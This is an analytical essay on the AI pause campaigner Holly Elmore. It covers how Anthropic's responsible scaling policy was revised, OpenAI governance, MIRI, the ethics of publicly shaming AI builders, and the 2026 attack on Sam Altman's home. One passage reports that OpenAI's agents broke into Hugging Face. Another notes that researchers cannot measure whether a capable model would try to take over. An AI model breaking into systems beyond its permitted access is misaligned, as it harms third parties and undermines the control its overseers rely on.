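A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a set of if-then commitments. The company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them as its models grow, and commits to having certain safeguards in place before it goes further. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the company must have filters that reliably block such requests and security that keeps thieves from copying the model. In the original scheme, a company that could not put the required safeguards in place had to stop.

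Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft its policy, defended the idea in *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to write that condition into the companies' rules. He expected companies to accept limits on future models more readily than limits on the ones they were selling. Governments could then make the voluntary rules compulsory, which is easier once most of an industry already follows them.

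Hubinger also explained that researchers could measure fairly reliably whether a model was able to do something dangerous if it tried, but did not know how to measure whether it would try. He therefore wanted the policies to say explicitly that once models became capable enough to take over, companies would have to stop until researchers understood them well enough to prove them safe, even if that never happened.

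This is close to what Elmore wants, but it starts later and relies on companies to restrain themselves until governments act. Hubinger thought "pause" was too vague for anyone to carry out. Some readers of his post replied that nobody could yet measure safety with a test, and that this was the reason to pause.

Other early supporters did not think voluntary rules were enough. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky (2023) described an ideal pause that might last for decades. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by someone who helped refine the idea, warned that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

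### Did Anthropic drop its commitments?

Elmore says that Anthropic dropped its commitments twice. The successive texts bear out part of this.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If rivals press ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause development and deployment | Their recklessness is no excuse |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Do not train or deploy | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards |
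| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only in certain cases | No promise to stop alone |

In October 2024 Anthropic loosened the policy but kept its main commitment. It replaced fixed tests with a broader argument that a model was far from dangerous, and began testing every six months instead of every three. It also added the clause about rivals. In March 2025 it gave up a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that might reach it. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from that May, still describes a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Elmore is wrong to say the company had already dropped the first set of commitments, though it had given itself a way to get out of them.

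In February 2026 Anthropic used the exit clause to drop its promise. It said that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It now publishes safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments", and reports on risk every three to six months. Outside experts review some of these reports.

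Some if-then commitments remain. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it is clearly in the lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its serious competitors can show this and it cannot match them. Neither rule applies when several careless companies are racing, which is the situation Elmore expects. In April the company added a reminder that it can pause whenever it sees fit, which any company can do without a policy.

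In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the rewrite in a personal capacity. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but granted that people could easily have thought the company was making a binding commitment. In an interview he went further, saying that a promise to pause regardless of competitors "was never the intent". The policy's first version does not fit that account well. A reader who returned to Hubinger's post quoted its statement that danger from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours" to pose one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, also describes the original as a commitment to pause.

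Elmore's charge is therefore right about the promise that mattered most. She goes too far in saying that the company "did violate its own commitments", if she means that it reached a point where it had to stop and carried on. The lapses Anthropic has admitted are small, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. But the timing of the rewrite supports her suspicion that companies abandon such promises just as the promises start to constrain them. According to Anthropic (2026), on 10 February 2026 it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and the rewrite came two weeks later.

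Hubinger's plan partly succeeded. He hoped governments would legislate, and GovAI credits company frameworks like this one with laying the groundwork for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a company that weakens its framework also weakens much of what the law requires of it.

### OpenAI and the trouble with trust

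In 2023 Elmore wrote that "we should not be entrusting our future to Sam Altman's beneficence". At that time a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss Altman. It did so in November, but pressure from staff and investors brought him back within days. Two of the directors who had voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to EA, and both lost their seats. Few insiders have had more formal power over an AI company, but these directors could not keep Altman out.

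OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in 2025. The nonprofit kept formal control, but investors now hold ordinary shares instead of a capped claim on profits. This strengthens Elmore's point about incentives, although she has recently criticized Anthropic more. She told Shapira that OpenAI at least signals that it will defer to elected government, while Anthropic behaves as if it should have the final word on how the military uses its model.

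A company's rules for stopping also depend on who decides whether it has reached the limit. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. The company had not confirmed whether the threshold had been reached, though it said it had deactivated the prototype involved and restricted access to it.

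On 5 September 2026 Elmore published a conversation with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising the AI industry, titled "Gary Marcus: Pause OpenAI NOW!" According to her summary, Marcus is not ready to pause AI but would pause OpenAI, because he thinks nobody can trust it. He is a useful ally, but new leadership at OpenAI might satisfy someone who distrusts the company, while Elmore would object to the same training run under any management.

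### MIRI and the search for allies

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, did the most to make alignment a technical subject, but it has since moved towards Elmore's position. Yudkowsky first wanted to build superintelligence, then to work out how to make it safe. MIRI now tells the public that nobody should build it and, like PauseAI US, asks for a treaty. Elmore's group held launch events in about four American cities for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, and she says people still join because they have read it.

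LessWrong's reaction to the book upset her. Its members seemed more interested in discussing critiques than in helping the book sell, and she concluded that they cared more about the subject than about saving the world. According to Shapira, the site's team replied that LessWrong exists to surface new ideas and that promotion is not its job. This policy is reasonable for a discussion site and is weak evidence about its members' motives, but it left the book without an organised community behind it.

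Elmore says MIRI has never supported PauseAI US in return. When she sent it drafts of open letters, MIRI could take two months to reply and then object to a single word, long after the letter had gone out. She thinks Yudkowsky still prefers clever specialists to a mass movement. She and Yudkowsky agree about company promises. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, as *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* records, Yudkowsky said he would have felt "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in it.

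Elmore wants to reach a broader public. Her greatest worry about campaigning in 2023 was that one party would adopt the cause. If Donald Trump said he wanted to "Pause AI", she wrote, his opponents might start defending the industry. To avoid this, she proposed a coalition too varied to be identified with one side. PauseAI Global has tried this in London. Transformer reported that its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told marchers there in early 2026 that they had come with different concerns, from labour to art, and had all concluded "slow down".

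The largest group of possible allies in the United States is people fighting data centres. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) counts more than 800 local groups in 49 states, and says that opposition blocked or delayed $130 billion of construction in the first quarter of 2026. Fewer data centres would mean less computing power for training. But many of these groups worry about water and electricity bills, and a company could satisfy them by paying for both or by building somewhere else.

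## Should people who build frontier AI be shamed?

Elmore wants the public to blame the people who build frontier AI, not just the governments that fail to regulate it, and to see building it as a moral wrong. Psychologists call this moralizing. Her public criticism of named people, which she terms "call-outs", is part of that effort.

### Why she thinks politeness fails

Elmore's argument begins with what the builders admit. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes a day when several Anthropic employees wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligence. If he is right, the employees are less dangerous than they believe, but their conduct still looks bad, just as it is wrong to fire a gun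 at someone when you think it is loaded, even if it turns out to be empty.

Elmore concludes that people who build frontier AI are knowingly exposing millions of others to a risk of death without asking them. She told Shapira that this is "criminally irresponsible" and that people can go to jail for breaking health codes, which guard against far smaller harms.

Elmore doesn't think gentle questions will change the minds of people who build frontier AI. If she humbly asked an Anthropic employee whether they had considered the danger, she expects they would say they had been thinking about AI safety for ten years and explain why the company has to build AI. An insult might get past that prepared answer, and she reasons that a good person will care more about what happens to the world than about having been insulted. In a June 2026 post on call-outs, she wrote that hesitating to correct the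 builders would "sell out the entire world for their comfort".

Shame could make an employee resign or make the next candidate turn the job down. Elmore gave Shapira no example of either.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, made a broader version of the argument in a May 2023 essay. He predicted that public disgust could slow AI more than regulation would. Researchers who were used to being admired would move to computer games or cybersecurity. Investors would sell their shares, and suppliers would stay away for fear of sharing the stigma. Governments would then find it easier to ban the work, as they did with chemical weapons and human cloning. Miller imagined a stigma so strong that landlords would refuse to rent to AI researchers, but he took no position on whether such a backlash would be good. Elmore's call-outs are narrower, since she criticises particular people for a choice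 they can reverse.

Miller also noticed that researchers in long-stigmatized fields, such as behaviour genetics, have become thick-skinned, partly because sensitive people stay out. He inferred that AI researchers, who aren't used to stigma, would be easy to drive away. But if shame works best on conscientious people, it adds to the insiders' worry about who would replace them. Elmore would have to answer that losing talent slows a company down more than losing conscientious staff makes it reckless, and nobody has measured either effect.

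### Joe Carlsmith, the "sellout"

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced in an essay that he was joining Anthropic. He wrote that companies like Anthropic were building a technology with a significant probability of "destroying the entire future of the human species". He considered the reasons against taking the job but decided he could still do some good there. Elmore called him a sellout on Twitter and described the essay as "grade A cope".

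Elmore told Shapira that this began her "call-out phase". She was angry that readers congratulated Carlsmith on his honesty. In her view, he had described a wrong in detail and then committed it, as if listing the objections had answered them. She also believes that Anthropic's employees took the arrival of someone so well liked as a sign that they had been right to join.

Carlsmith can't claim ignorance, so he is a good test of her argument. But a sellout is someone who gives up a principle for money or status, and his essay does not show that he did. Someone who expects the companies to go ahead with or without him can consistently believe that he should try to improve what they build. To refute him, Elmore needs to show that his presence does more harm than his work does good. Her point about staff morale is a start, but she doesn't make that comparison by calling him a sellout.

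When EA Forum members argued over one of Elmore's attacks, one warned that tolerating personal attacks creates a hostile environment and discourages honest discussion. Another thought she had "just said what a lot of people were feeling". Elmore says she thought the Carlsmith remark was mild and was surprised by the reaction. That reaction suggests that people in these circles do feel the shame, but Carlsmith still took the job.

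Shapira suggested that recruits could use the same pressure in another way, by agreeing to join only on certain conditions, such as the right to state on their public profiles that they work at Anthropic and that somebody should stop it. If enough sought-after candidates insisted together, the company might have to agree. Elmore said she wished people would do something like that, but pointed out that Anthropic had already gone back on commitments.

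### Holly's basilisk

Elmore has also tried to make builders think about how the future will judge them. Her 2026 blog post *Holly's basilisk* imagines an AI disaster that kills enough people to turn the world against the AI companies but leaves most of humanity alive. Governments impose a pause and then put the builders on trial, in what she suggests calling "the Berkeley trials".

The name plays on Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future superintelligence tortures people who did not help to build it. Elmore thinks some people in AI are afraid of being left out of the elite in a world with superintelligence, but never ask what would happen to them if the world stopped building it. She told Shapira that they compare a chance of enormous wealth with the disappointment of missing out, and she wants them to include the other possible outcomes. The last row of the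 table comes from a reader's reply to her post.

| What happens | Someone who keeps building | Someone who leaves now |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence goes well | Wealth and a place in the elite | Misses the rewards |
| Superintelligence kills everyone | Dies | Dies |
| People survive a disaster and impose a pause | Disgrace, trial and perhaps prison | Little or no blame |
| A pause comes before any disaster | Keeps a good name, and may even get thanks | Keeps a good name |

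The second row gives a purely selfish person no reason to leave if they think one resignation changes nothing, because the result is the same either way. The third row does give them a reason, because only the people who stayed would face trial. Suppose they think the first outcome has a 10% chance and the third has a 20% chance. Leaving aside salary, they should quit if disgrace and prison would be more than half as bad as the rewards would be good.

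This assumes a disaster of a very particular size. Elmore herself says that hoping for one is ghastly and that the world cannot safely wait for it. This also assumes that a court would punish people for work that was legal when they did it. She cites the Nuremberg trials, where the Allies prosecuted Nazi leaders for crimes against humanity, a new category of crime. But the Nazis killed deliberately, whereas an AI company in her scenario would have killed through recklessness. The first trial also dealt with leaders, so an ordinary engineer might reasonably expect to escape punishment.

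The threat could also backfire. Someone who expects to go to prison after a pause has a reason to oppose the pause, or to hide an accident that might lead to one. Elmore partly addresses this by saying that prosecutors might spare people who helped make AI safe afterwards. That would be a sensible bargain, but it would weaken the threat.

Shapira thought retroactive punishment was beside the point, and that campaigners should get a law passed and then punish people who broke it. Elmore answered that she was not proposing a policy and cared about punishment only as a way to prevent harm. She wanted builders to imagine looking back on what they had done, and then to leave. If that is its purpose, the thought experiment does not require a court, but it will persuade only people who care what later generations think of them.

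### Does campaigning corrupt judgement?

Many of the people Elmore wants to recruit have a different worry, that campaigning will damage their ability to think. They often put it in terms from Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset*, which contrasts scouts, who try to find out what is true, with soldiers, who defend a position. Elmore says people in EA and the rationalist community took this as a warning against any kind of persuasion. She saw some of them shake with fear at joining a protest, because someone might photograph them next to an "unnuanced" sign.

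She replied in 2024 with *Scouts need soldiers for their work to be worth anything*, the source of her image of maps that nobody acts on. A good scout, she wrote, will fight to be heard when a commander ignores a report. She compared protesters to the insecticide-treated bed nets that EA donors pay for. Researchers should look for problems before they send out the nets, she argued, but a net that hesitated over every possible harm would protect nobody. She says she was a scout when she designed her campaign, and is an officer when she plans a protest and a soldier when she attends one, without losing the ability to think.

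In a dialogue with Elmore and colleagues, Rob Miles described how campaigning could distort people's thinking. He compared careful reasoning to making computer chips in a clean room, and politics to mud wrestling. In his account, a campaigner phrases a claim to persuade people, forgets why, and comes to believe the distorted version. Speaking confidently in public makes it harder to admit doubt later, and people who build an identity around a position find it painful to notice their mistakes. Miles doubted that people could keep the two ways of thinking separate.

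Elmore answered that people can switch between them. She added that campaigning had been hard and thankless, so she was not drifting towards whatever was easiest. But hardship doesn't protect much against the process Miles described, because someone who has given up a lot for a cause has a stronger motive to keep believing in it. Miles moved some way towards her view, and by the end he suspected that rationalists were being irrational in refusing to consider advocacy seriously, though he still didn't want to do the work himself.

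The best reply to the 2024 post accepted that scouts need soldiers. Its writer pointed out that other people had scouted just as carefully and concluded that a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm, and that a badly fought political battle can be worse than none. These people dispute Elmore's claim that the case for more time is "kind of a no-brainer". Other readers supported her, including one who had worked in animal protection and said that some of the most determined soldiers they knew were also the scouts they most admired.

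Another commenter said her argument relied on the literal meaning of a metaphor. Elmore called the comment "obnoxiously posed", compared it to grading her paper, and said such nitpicking was making the forum terrible. She later told the commenter that her frustration went much deeper than that remark. This was only one bad-tempered exchange. But campaigners who want to keep their judgement need people to tell them when they are wrong, and an answer like Elmore's discourages people from doing so.

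### Calm voices and missing feelings

In June 2025, Elmore wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* that EA had a "serious courage problem" because its members feared losing the respect of a technical elite. She also thinks people who talk about extinction without visible alarm teach their listeners not to take it seriously.

Elmore's main example is again Zvi Mowshowitz. He gives high odds of catastrophe, but on Twitter he writes enthusiastically about Claude and complains when it is down for maintenance. Elmore says this spreads the idea that you can expect a product to kill everyone and still love it.

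Shapira pointed out that he does much the same. He is enthusiastic about Anthropic's coding tool and owns shares in Google. Elmore called the investment "playing with fire" and admitted that she sometimes uses chatbots herself, though she never lets them choose her words.

Tone is weak evidence of what someone believes. A surgeon can be calm about an operation that might kill the patient, and readers may trust Mowshowitz's warnings more because he also acknowledges the technology's strengths. Buying shares or paying for a product is better evidence because it involves a choice. Still, most people have no time to study the arguments and will judge the danger partly by how worried the experts seem.

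Shapira recalled Mowshowitz writing that he was reaching his limit with Elmore and that the volume of criticism seemed high for someone in his role. Elmore said she had posted only three tweets and had not expected him to be so sensitive. She conceded that she says many things "with more anger than would be necessary".

### Guessing at motives

Shapira agrees with Elmore that joining a frontier company may be seriously wrong, and he credits her with saying so when others would not. But he objects when she goes on to say why someone joined. She had publicly claimed to know the private wishes of a policy expert who joined OpenAI, and Shapira told her that she could not know them. Two people can behave the same way for opposite reasons. When she guesses wrong, he said, people argue about the insult and miss her moral point.

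Elmore calls the demand for charitable interpretation "toxic charity". She argues that companies and their employees sometimes misrepresent their intentions, and that a rule against inferring motives makes this harder to expose. In her view, the AI industry in particular depends on the benefit of the doubt, because people keep giving it until a disaster happens.

Elmore is right that people sometimes have to infer motives, as juries do, but juries hear evidence and a defence first. Her argument also doesn't need the inference. If it is wrong to build a technology that you think may kill everyone, it is wrong whether you do it out of idealism or for money. She would lose little by dropping the guesses except the power to hurt people, which she regards as part of the method.

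Elmore says Eliezer Yudkowsky also dislikes the call-outs. Her account is the only public record of their private conversation. According to her, he compared calling out company employees to executing prisoners of war and told her he was afraid of what she would do with power in his movement. She says she replied that these people were not her prisoners, and that she was using words, from a distance, to make them feel ashamed of something they were actually doing.

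That answers the comparison if his point was about cruelty. But armies also spare prisoners so that enemy soldiers will be willing to surrender. A movement that wants people to quit AI companies has a similar reason to make quitting safe, since someone who expects contempt from both sides may decide to stay. Elmore does tell builders that they can change and leave, but her insults attract more attention.

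### Can a minority win a contest of blame?

Miller defended stigma in an online discussion by pointing out that opponents of slavery and landmines had used it. A commenter replied that stigma works only after most people agree. In parts of India where most people are vegetarian, disapproval seems to deter meat eaters. Where hardly anyone objects to meat, calling meat eaters evil starts a "moral duel", in which onlookers must decide whether the accused or the accuser is the bad person. Both lose standing, which hurts a small movement more.

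The commenter added that AI campaigners are in an especially awkward position because they rely on the people they condemn. Much of the public takes extinction seriously only because leading AI scientists and company heads have said it could happen. People forced to choose between these experts and a protester who calls them villains may side with the experts. The commenter suggested blaming chief executives and leaving ordinary researchers alone.

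Miller answered that most people already worry about AI and only need to discover that they are the majority. Elmore could add that an admission is more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests, and that people can believe a tobacco executive who says cigarettes kill while still despising him.

But the polls Elmore relies on asked about policies, not about whether working for an AI company is wrong. Someone can want safety standards and still be proud of a daughter who works at Anthropic. Most people support precaution, but there is no comparable evidence that most people blame those who work at AI companies, so the commenter's warning still applies to Elmore's call-outs.

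Some Americans already see AI as a moral matter. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint from Michael Inzlicht's psychology laboratory, surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% were opposed, depending on the use. Most opponents gave answers that psychologists associate with moral conviction, such as saying their view would not change even if the AI turned out to be beneficial.

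The researchers then invited participants back, 75 days later in one group and 573 days later in another, for a task AI could help with. Each standard deviation increase in a person's earlier moralization score was associated with 42% less use of AI. This is encouraging for a campaigner because it suggests that moral feelings about AI last and go along with real choices. But the uses in the research included art and romantic companions, and people who reject those on principle may not care whether frontier AI is safe.

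Elmore's demand depends on consequences, since she would let development resume once it was safe. But a movement built on moral disgust might refuse to end a pause even after the evidence changed. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that absolute moral opposition to AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what researchers know about AI and about how people moralize. One of the preprint's researchers told a reader that people should moralize as little as possible, and only in ways that respond to evidence.

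In a related argument, *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* claims that people evolved to see wrongdoing too readily, especially when their emotions are strong, because trusting a cheat harmed our ancestors more than wrongly suspecting an honest person. People then look for reasons to justify the reaction. This is a good reason to check outrage before acting on it. But the same reasoning helps Elmore's case a little, because a false alarm about extinction would also do less harm than a missed threat.

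### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious objection to this kind of language is that it could get somebody killed. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. It hit an outside gate while Altman and his family slept, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Will Be Met With Violence* reported that they were unharmed. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He was in custody that month, and these are allegations, not court findings. Police also arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to him, for shooting at the house within 48 hours of the first attack.

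The suspect had posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI Global's public Discord server, which is separate from the one run by Elmore's organisation, PauseAI US. He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. Elmore told Shapira that he had never finished joining PauseAI Global. She said he had posted nothing violent on the server, though moderators had warned him over a remark like "this is the end". She also said he had gone there to talk about pausing AI only "once or twice", which is hard to reconcile with 34 messages.

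PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who criticises the AI safety movement, argued that PauseAI's rhetoric had led to the attack. Elmore replied that Weiss-Blatt was blaming people just for saying that AI is dangerous. She said that, by the same logic, calling her a violent revolutionary could inspire somebody to attack her, and that she had received some frightening comments.

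One case can't show whether pause campaigns make violence more likely. The suspect had written online about extinction from AI, but he could have found that idea in a bestselling book or in statements by the companies' own leaders. Transformer pointed out that climate activists have warned of catastrophe for decades, yet this hasn't led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. Political organising may even prevent some attacks by giving angry people something else to do.

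The charge is stronger when Elmore blames individuals, because a call-out, unlike a general warning about AI, names a target, and an unstable reader may not share her commitment to nonviolence. PauseAI Global disowned her leadership in September, citing her attacks on people's character. Elmore does not publish addresses or ask anyone to hurt the people she names, and when she imagined punishing AI builders, she specified an international court and ruled out vigilantes.

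Other campaigners have been less careful. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to "burn them down", meaning the labs. He later said he regretted the words. Elmore's call-outs are much milder, but they carry a risk that a campaign aimed at companies and laws would mostly avoid. To justify that risk, she would need evidence that call-outs persuade people to leave the labs, and so far she has little.
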